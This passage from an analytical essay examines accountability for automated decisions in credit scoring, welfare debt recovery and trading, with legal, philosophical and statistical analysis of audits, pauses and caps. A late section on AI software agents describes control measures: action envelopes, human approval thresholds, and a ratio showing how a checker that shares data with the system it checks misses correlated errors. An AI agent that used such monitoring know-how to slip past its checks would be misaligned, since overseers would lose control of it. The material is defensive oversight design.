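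The committee report includes an estimate of how much work contested scores will create. It assumes that people make 8 million enquiries a year to about a dozen affected companies, that 5% get a result that is not positive, and that 5% of those contest it:

8,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 20,000 cases a year

At 15 minutes each, the cases would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time employees for the whole country. The Bundestag report calls the number of cases a very rough guess, and the estimate was meant to calculate compliance costs, not to set a standard. The 15 minutes include finding the data and writing a reply. That might be enough time to notice that a bill belongs to someone else, but not to get the telephone company to acknowledge the error.

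SCHUFA has also changed its score. In March 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported the launch of a version that consumers can calculate themselves. SCHUFA says that people and companies now see the same score for the first time. This is an improvement on trade secrecy, but only if the lender uses the new score. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched, and it expects about 50% by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before they can switch. Until her bank does, an applicant may calculate a score that played no part in its decision, just as the Austrian customer's excellent rating had nothing to do with her refusal.

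People may not understand their credit rating even when they can check the formula behind it. Complaints collected by vzbv (2026) describe ratings that fell from "very good" to "good" or lower although the person's finances had not changed. The complaints do not show how common this is. An obvious explanation is the change of formula, but people can't learn from the new formula what the old, secret one had counted in their favour.

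### The right to a review under EU credit law

EU Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever an assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. Unlike the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right still applies when a human reviewer merely signs off on the decision. The applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

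The directive covers loans, so the Austrian phone contract would probably fall outside it. The directive also sets no minimum time for a review and does not require the reviewer to look beyond the original file. The bankers in the European lending experiment had only the facts the model had, and a reviewer who reloads the nurse's bureau record will find the same unpaid bill. The nurse may have to use one right against the bureau to find and correct the entry, and then another against the lender to get a new decision.

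Member states had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Germany and Austria, whose courts referred these credit cases, both missed the first deadline. The Bundestag passed the German act on 17 April 2026, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026), and the Austrian parliament was still debating its bill on 21 May, according to the record of the Nationalrat (2026). Because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private lenders, an applicant in a country with no law in place by November 2026 cannot simply rely on the directive against her bank.

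The directive aims at full harmonisation, so governments may not add stricter consumer protections on the points it covers. An Austrian opposition member complained about this in the debate. *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026), a statement by the research institute iff, likewise says that the German legislature had limited discretion.

In Germany, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) requires lenders to tell a borrower if they used automated processing to personalise an offer. The nurse would learn that software had set her price, but not that a false bill had raised it. The law also bars banks from tying the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to how many applications they approve. This discourages reckless lending, but would not on its own stop a bank from rewarding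 reviewers who leave the system's refusals unchanged.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law gives applicants no general right to have a person reconsider a refusal, but it has long required lenders to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

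If the lender relied on a bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the notice to name the bureau and to say that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. SCHUFA offered the same defence. The disclaimer does less damage in America because the lender has to give the reasons itself, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute its contents.

Identifying the principal reasons for a denial is not straightforward, even with a simple points system. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender, among other methods, to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with all applicants. Suppose a rejected applicant has 90 points for payment history and 40 for income. People who just passed average 110 and 65, so her largest shortfall is income. Applicants as a whole average 130 and 70, so her largest shortfall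 is payment history. Both answers are accurate, but they would lead her to try to improve different things. In a machine-learning model, where the effect of one factor depends on the others, the number of defensible ways to attribute the decision to individual factors is even larger.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, addressed algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if the real reason is something else. Under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and moved away from this kind of guidance, so the circulars are now weak evidence of how it would enforce the law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act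 and the regulation, not from the circulars.

States can also act against lenders. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that one of its models had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects. She also alleged that an automatic rule had rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and that Earnest had failed to give people accurate reasons for refusals. Earnest agreed to test and oversee its models. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

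### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that he had received a credit limit 20 times his wife's on Apple's new credit card, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap. Hansson said that customer service staff could only attribute the difference to the algorithm, and that his wife's limit went up after his complaint attracted attention.

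New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the Apple Card. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit histories generally got similar results. Spouses who share their money may still have different histories, for example if one has only been an additional user on the other's card. But the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which had left customers without a usable explanation.

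The law on refusal notices was of little help here because someone who accepts a card with a low limit has not legally been refused credit. The bank therefore does not have to give her the specific reasons it would have to give a rejected applicant.

A credit decision can therefore be fair without being answerable. Going by the department's findings, the bank's decisions were lawful and probably consistent, but the people affected could not find that out until a regulator had spent more than a year on the data. A lender could also tell an applicant accurately that it refused her because of her college's default rate, and that might be a bad reason, but she could at least object to it. Raising one prominent customer's limit made the bank's decisions neither fairer nor more answerable, because it gave no reason and left everyone else's limit unchanged.

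A lender may be found to have acted lawfully because it treated men and women with similar credit histories alike, but that comparison cannot show whether the histories themselves are fair to women. For example, a couple's accounts may always have been in the husband's name.

### What automation improves

*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019) found that technology-based lenders in the United States processed mortgage applications about 20% faster than other lenders, without a higher default rate. MYbank lent to millions of small firms, many of which had little collateral to offer an ordinary bank.

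The best evidence that automation can reduce bias comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders distributed government-backed loans during the pandemic. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Because the lenders bore no credit risk, these findings are evidence about removing staff from application processing, and are of little use for judging whether credit scores are fair.

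The evidence on pricing is more mixed. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers paid more than others who posed the same risk to the lender. The gap was smaller at technology-based lenders on some government-insured loans, but about the same on a large class of other mortgages. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain when machine learning replaced older ways of predicting default.

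Together, these studies support automating the steps where a clerk could lose a file or come to dislike an applicant. They provide much weaker evidence that a more powerful model will treat groups more equally.

### One model, many lenders

An error in a credit score can affect applicants at every lender that uses it, whereas a prejudiced loan officer can refuse only the people who come to his branch. Suppose that 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and that each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them, making 30,000 wrong refusals in all. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse only about 100 people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 100,000). If they use the same score and the same cut-off, all three will refuse the same 10,000 people, about a hundred times as many, even though each lender's error rate is still 10%.

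Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing a model can make decisions worse overall even when that model is more accurate than what any single firm would use alone. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary rule may be tolerable in one firm but wrongs people when it shuts them out of a whole range of opportunities. Real lenders differ in their cut-offs and in the other data they use, so the calculation overstates the effect. But lenders face pressure towards uniformity. The new SCHUFA score replaces six industry-specific scores, which lets consumers check one number but also means that more companies will rely on it.

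An applicant who is refused repeatedly can fix the problem herself if the mistake is in her file. As with the nurse's phone bill, one correction at the bureau helps her with every lender that uses its data. If the mistake is in the model, her file is accurate and she has nothing to correct. A reviewer at one bank may make an exception for her, but the next bank will refuse her, and each bank will see only an ordinary number of refusals.

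SCHUFA's treatment of credit enquiries is a modest example. According to PwC Legal, critics said the old method penalised people for comparing offers from several lenders. Those people could not fix this by disputing an entry, because they had made the enquiries. The new method counts all enquiries within 28 days as one, which fixes the problem for anyone whose lender has switched to the new score.

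## Whether people can keep control by setting limits in advance

No reviewer at a bank could have changed how SCHUFA counted credit enquiries, but the people who designed the score could, and eventually did. Much of the harm in the earlier cases also came from choices that people had time to consider, such as using income averaging or leaving a disused function on Knight Capital's router.

A critic of premise 1, which makes responsibility depend on effective control, can argue that control over the system is enough, even if nobody controls the individual decision. On this view, when decisions are too fast to review, responsibility moves from the clerk who signs them to the people who chose the system, its rules and its pace. Those people can set advance limits, which specify before the system runs what it may do, how fast and how much, and what will stop it.

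### Tracing

Philosophers usually explain tracing with a drunk driver. In *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009), Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By then he is too drunk to avoid the accident, but he is still responsible because he had control over whether to get drunk and knew, or should have known, what alcohol does to drivers. Tracing requires both conditions. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

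It is harder to say how much a person must have foreseen. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many apparent cases of tracing fail the knowledge requirement. In one of his examples, a 15-year-old makes himself rude and inconsiderate because he thinks girls like it. Decades later, as a middle manager, he lays off staff cruelly and without a thought. He seems responsible, but no teenager could have foreseen those layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it is enough that he could have foreseen treating some people badly at some point because of the character he was acquiring.

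What the head of the benefits office could have foreseen also depends on how the outcome is described. He could not have foreseen that this tenant would lose her flat over a duplicated wage report. He could have foreseen that the system would make some mistakes, but so would careful clerks, so that isn't enough to blame him. The useful description is between these two, that some refusals will rest on wage records that employers got wrong. If he knew or should have known that, and launched the system without a way to catch such cases, responsibility for refusing her claim traces back to him.

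Philosophers still disagree about tracing. *More Trouble with Tracing* grants that Fischer and Tognazzini's reply may work against Vargas's own examples, but does not accept that it settles the matter. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) describes a rival view that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like Dan are responsible, which would make tracing unnecessary. The disagreement makes little difference for administrators, since launching a system carelessly counts against them whether or not tracing is needed.

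### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends tracing from cases like Dan's, with one person and one car, to many people working with machines that act largely by themselves. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Some held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others thought a commander could keep control by following a proper procedure when deciding whether to use the weapon at all. The dispute over whether to review every benefit decision or set limits in advance has the same structure.

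Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in time or space. But they think existing procedures may not be enough, and they propose two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would have acted differently if those had been different. For example, one image program seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error until someone noticed that it was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Income averaging had a similar defect because it used total yearly income when the law required income for each fortnight. Tests on people with steady earnings would not have revealed this defect.

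Designers can also meet the tracking condition by changing where a system operates. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control in a lane without cyclists. A benefits office could apply its matching rule only to applicants who had one employer all year and send everyone else to a clerk.

Meaningful human control makes someone responsible for a system, but it doesn't make the system acceptable, because the human reasons the system follows may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because it suits her purpose, has meaningful control and is culpable for the result. So would be a minister who wanted quick savings and knowingly accepted that the system would produce false debts.

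The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets the condition, because each has only half of the required understanding. This resembles the vacuum Romanchuk and Bondar describe, in which nobody has both authority and capacity.

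They also describe a duty to check in advance. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should confirm before the flight, or have others confirm, that it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. Its designers should make this check possible. An official who buys a benefits system has a similar duty before launch, but can't fulfill it if the supplier refuses to disclose error rates.

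### Robodebt and Knight Capital

These ideas imply four requirements for automated decisions. The person who made the earlier choice must have been able to foresee the kind of error that occurred, must have had the authority to set limits, and must have been able to learn of failures while the system was running. Others must also be able to identify that person later.

| Requirement | Robodebt | Knight Capital |
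|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Government lawyers warned in 2014 | A faulty router was foreseeable, but apparently nobody linked the reused setting to the old function |
| Authority | Ministers and senior officials had it | Managers had it, and had set a $2 million limit that nothing enforced |
| Learning of failures | Complaints were loud by early 2017 | Staff did not treat the 97 warning emails as alerts |
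| Identification | It took a royal commission | The SEC charged the firm but no individual |

The objection holds up well in the case of Robodebt. The people who could have refused to use averaging were responsible for the false debts, and the speed of the computers did not excuse them. But foresight and authority were partly split between different people. Morrison had authority as minister but received misleading advice. An official who misleads a minister can therefore prevent responsibility from being traced to the person with the most power.

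At Knight, responsibility can be traced more easily to a negligent firm than to a person. The chief executive had signed off on the controls but did not know they were faulty. The technicians knew parts of the code, but perhaps none knew enough to see the danger. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's strict condition, the router may have been outside meaningful human control before it sent its first wrong order.

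Both cases also show a weakness in the objection. Someone who could have set limits and did not may deserve the blame for what followed, even though nobody controlled it. Tracing can establish responsibility afterwards, but people would have had control at the time only if they had set limits and connected them to the machine.

### What limits can do

The number of wrong decisions that a system makes before people stop it is roughly

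*N* = *r* · *e* · *t*

where *r* is the decision rate, *e* the share of decisions that are wrong and *t* the time people need to notice the fault, judge it and act. For the invented debt agency's 26-week fault, *N* is 26,000.

A cap on volume lowers *r*. If the agency sent no more than 5,000 notices a week, the same fault would produce 6,500 wrong ones. A cap on value, such as holding every debt above $5,000 for a clerk, can limit the damage with less loss of output. Caps work even against faults nobody has imagined, because they do not depend on recognising a mistake. But they delay good decisions too, and a cap on refusals needs a rule for the remaining applicants, who should go to a person instead of into a queue.

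Staged release keeps *r* low while *e* is least certain. Suppose the agency sends only 400 notices in its first week and its reviewers check them all, which takes 300 hours, or half of their combined time that week. About 20 notices will be wrong and the reviewers will find 16, enough to justify stopping. A full launch would have sent 1,000 wrong notices that week. But the test is reliable only if the first 400 recipients resemble those who come later. If they all had steady jobs, averaging would pass the test even if it produced many errors for people with irregular work.

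A delay before an irreversible step gives people more time to notice a mistake, judge it and act. The agency could send its letters at once but wait eight weeks before taking money from anyone's wages. The delay helps only if somebody reads the replies in the meantime.

An automatic stop halts the system when some measurement passes a threshold, which reduces *t* because officials don't have to debate whether to act. This may be its main advantage for public agencies, given how long officials kept Robodebt running after they had been warned. Someone can still override the stop, but has to do so deliberately and under their own name.

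Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Knight's engineers tried it during the crisis and made matters worse. An agency could rehearse a rollback by issuing 50 invented debts in a test system and then reversing them, including the messages to the tax office and the debt collector. If the collector still has a record of any debt afterward, staff have found the problem before it affects anyone.

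### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have tried automatic stops under real conditions. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager was using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to *The Flash Crash*, the program sold about 35,000 of them, worth around $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 while prices fell rapidly. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

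At that moment an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause was meant to prevent a rush of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level and can push it down further. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and the contract soon began to recover.

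The pause worked without anyone having to find the cause first. It gave buyers a chance to return, and their orders pushed prices back up. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

CME Group, which owns the exchange, credited the pause with helping the recovery. It pointed out that futures and shares had fallen almost in tandem until 2:45:28, and that shares, which had no such control, kept falling steeply after that. The company was defending its own product, but comparing two linked markets gives better evidence than the recovery alone. Still, this was a single event, and a control triggered by extreme falls will often start near the lowest price, so some recovery might follow even without it.

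The pause did not protect the rest of the market. Buyers disappeared from many individual shares at about the same time, and some trades were made at a penny or at $100,000, according to CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the two American regulators of futures and securities. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Such a reversal is unusual outside markets; a benefits office, for example, cannot cancel an eviction by agreement that evening. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news caused a fall (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

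Regulators also require controls before an order reaches the market. The American market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders, to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and to launch new algorithms within preset limits. The American rule already applied to Knight in August 2012 but did not prevent the loss.

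### A pause in a benefits office or a bank

A five-second pause was enough in Chicago because thousands of traders were watching the price, had money at stake and could judge for themselves what the contract was worth. CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, which documents a similar control, explains that a brief halt lets customers enter orders and "re-establish the proper market prices". A benefits office has no similar crowd that can supply a claimant's true income. The claimant needs days or weeks to find her payslips, and staff need time to trace a fault. A pause there must therefore last much longer, and somebody must be assigned to use it.

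The effect of a pause also depends on what is paused. Pausing debt collection costs recipients nothing, but pausing decisions on claims leaves people without money. For claims, the equivalent of a pause is a provisional payment. Suppose that one refusal in 20 is wrong and that the office pays every refused tenant $900 for one month while it checks. For every wrongly refused tenant, it will pay $17,100 to 19 others who are not entitled. If it recovers half of that, it spends $8,550 to protect each wrongly refused tenant. That is a lot for a month's rent, though perhaps not for avoiding an eviction. Restricting provisional payments to tenants whose records conflict would reduce the cost.

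A lender could send refusals to staff for review whenever the refusal rate suddenly rose, say from 20% to 35%. The delay would lose it little business, because refused applicants bring in none. This check could catch a corrupted data feed within an hour. It would not help the nurse with somebody else's phone bill on her file, because one wrong refusal would not noticeably change the rate.

### What a sample can find

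A sampling audit can detect steady faults that cause no surge. The debt agency's reviewers, who can check a random 800 notices properly each week, will find about 32 errors, or 4%. The uncertainty from sampling is modest:

0.04 ± 1.96 · √(0.04 · 0.96 / 800) ≈ 2.6% to 5.4%

A range calculated this way will contain the long-run rate in about 95 of 100 such audits. It covers only the errors that reviewers can find. Dividing it by 0.8 to allow for the errors they miss gives 3.3% to 6.7%. With either range, the agency would know within a week that it has a serious problem.

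The agency could connect the audit to an automatic stop. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of 1% and halts new notices whenever reviewers find 14 or more errors in 800. At the tolerated rate, they would find about six, and the system would stop by chance roughly once in three years. At an error rate of 5%, it would almost certainly stop in the first week. The reviewers would then have five weeks of corrections to make instead of 130.

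Rare faults are much harder to find. If a share *f* of notices has a fault and reviewers recognise it with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one case in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *f* · *d*)ⁿ

For a fault in one notice in 10,000, with *d* at 0.8 and *n* at 800, the chance of finding it is about 6% a week. The agency would need about 11 weeks for a 50% chance of finding it and 47 weeks for a 95% chance, while two more people received such a notice every week. Even then, the reviewers might not recognise a pattern, because the one case would appear among about 32 ordinary errors. If they found no errors in 800 checks, more than 90 of that week's notices could still be wrong.

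Reviewers can improve these odds if they suspect where a fault lies. Suppose both faulty notices each week go to people in a group of 400, such as those who changed employers in the same month. If the agency used 200 of its 800 checks on that group, its chance of catching at least one would rise from 6% to 64%. But the agency would have to think of checking that group first. Complaints are an easy way to get such ideas, which is one reason to have auditors read them.

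### Approval before use

Someone has to decide what error rate is tolerable and whether the system should run at all. Green proposes that "institutional oversight" replace human oversight of individual decisions as the main way to regulate government algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision in question and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

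The debt agency would have to say publicly how many errors its 20 reviewers catch when they have 1.8 minutes per notice, which would embarrass it. The department behind Robodebt would have had to defend averaging as a lawful basis for a debt before it sent any letters. The process would also help with tracing, because it would leave a record of who knew what and who approved the system.

Approval can mean as little as a clerk's signature if the approving body has only an afternoon to read a long report. But the body has a better chance than a clerk of reviewing carefully, since it decides on a few systems instead of thousands of notices. A more serious weakness is that systems and laws change after approval. The software that cancelled Australian jobseekers' payments applied rules that were lawful until parliament amended the Act. Approval would need to lapse whenever the law, the data or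 the model changed. Majorities may also approve of a system that treats an unpopular minority badly, so courts would still be needed to hear challenges.

### Limits for software agents

Proposals in 2026 apply the same idea to AI agents. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) considers agents that write, defend and test software. Because some attacks move too fast for anyone to approve each response, Ghanem proposes that a named, accountable person set an "action envelope" beforehand, which defines what an agent may do at machine speed. Actions inside it must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and people check a sample of them afterwards. Other actions need approval first, and if they cannot wait, the agent may not take them.

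Five factors determine how much freedom an agent gets: how serious a mistake would be, how easily someone can undo it, whether there is enough time for a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the agent's inputs. An agent may block a suspicious internet address if the block expires automatically. It may not change login code without approval, because a mistake there could be serious and there is time to review the change. Only people may widen the agent's limits, and the organisation records who made each change to them.

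The independent check matters because many automatic stops rely on another machine to notice errors. Ghanem proposes to measure independence with a ratio:

*ρ* = (share of the system's own errors that the checker misses) / (share of separately planted errors that it misses)

If *ρ* is 1, the checker is no worse at catching this system's errors than at catching other errors. Suppose the debt agency's automated checker misses 20% of planted errors but 50% of the errors the first system actually makes, because both read the same tax record. Then *ρ* is 2.5, and the checker lets through 500 of the 1,000 wrong notices each week, rather than the 200 expected from its test results. A check against payslips would probably catch more of these errors than a second model trained on the same records.

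A framework that Singapore introduced in January 2026 takes a similar approach, according to an opinion article in the Norwegian publication Digi.no. It limits agents to defined mandates and zones, uses other agents to watch for unusual behaviour, and involves people only at critical and irreversible steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also proposes a control system that includes a "budget and breaker" function.

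There is little evidence so far of how well these designs work. Ghanem presents the paper's central claims as hypotheses and specifies what would refute them, but leaves the thresholds to the accountable person. Defining reversibility by what the organisation can tolerate is also a problem. The city could tolerate taking four months to reverse its refusal of the tenant's rent support, but she could not. For decisions about people, the time limit should depend on how long the person affected can wait. The envelope would then include sending the tenant a letter asking her to check a figure, but not refusing her rent support.

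### Who sets the limits

The people best placed to set limits often gain from speed. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that stopping for a day costs a lender $5,000 in lost business, and a wrong refusal costs the lender $100 and the applicant $2,000. The lender gains from stopping only if it prevents more than 50 wrong refusals. If the applicants' losses count too, preventing three is enough to justify stopping. With about 274 applications a day, the lender would choose to stop when around 18% were wrongly refused, although the right threshold would be about 1%. A regulator can correct this by setting the threshold itself or by making the lender pay for more of the harm, but either way it needs the lender's error rates, which the lender does not want to collect.

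Competition makes the problem worse. A lender that waits a day before confirming a loan loses customers to one that answers in a second, even if both lenders would prefer to wait. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note a similar pressure in war, where the advantage of speed may influence how much human judgement commanders consider acceptable. The pause in Chicago avoided this because the exchange imposed it on every trader in the contract at once. In June 2010 American regulators did the same for shares, with five-minute halts across all exchanges after sharp price moves. Public agencies have no competitors, but a savings target can have the same effect on them.

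Limits also govern averages rather than individual cases. An agency might keep its error rate below 1%, stop whenever the audit required it and publish everything, and still refuse the tenant because of a duplicated wage report. For her, control would still require a person who looks at her case and can change the result in time.

Appeals and audits compete for the same reviewers, but there may be enough reviewers for both. In the earlier calculation, 140 people a week appealed against wrong notices. Suppose another 190 people, 1% of those with correct notices, also appeal. At 45 minutes each, the 330 appeals take about 248 of the reviewers' 600 hours. The remaining time is enough to audit 470 notices, and the range around a finding of 4% widens only to between 2.2% and 5.8%. The agency could hear everyone who objected and still learn within a week that its notices had a common fault. It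 could then search its records for the same fault and correct the notices of people who had paid without appealing.
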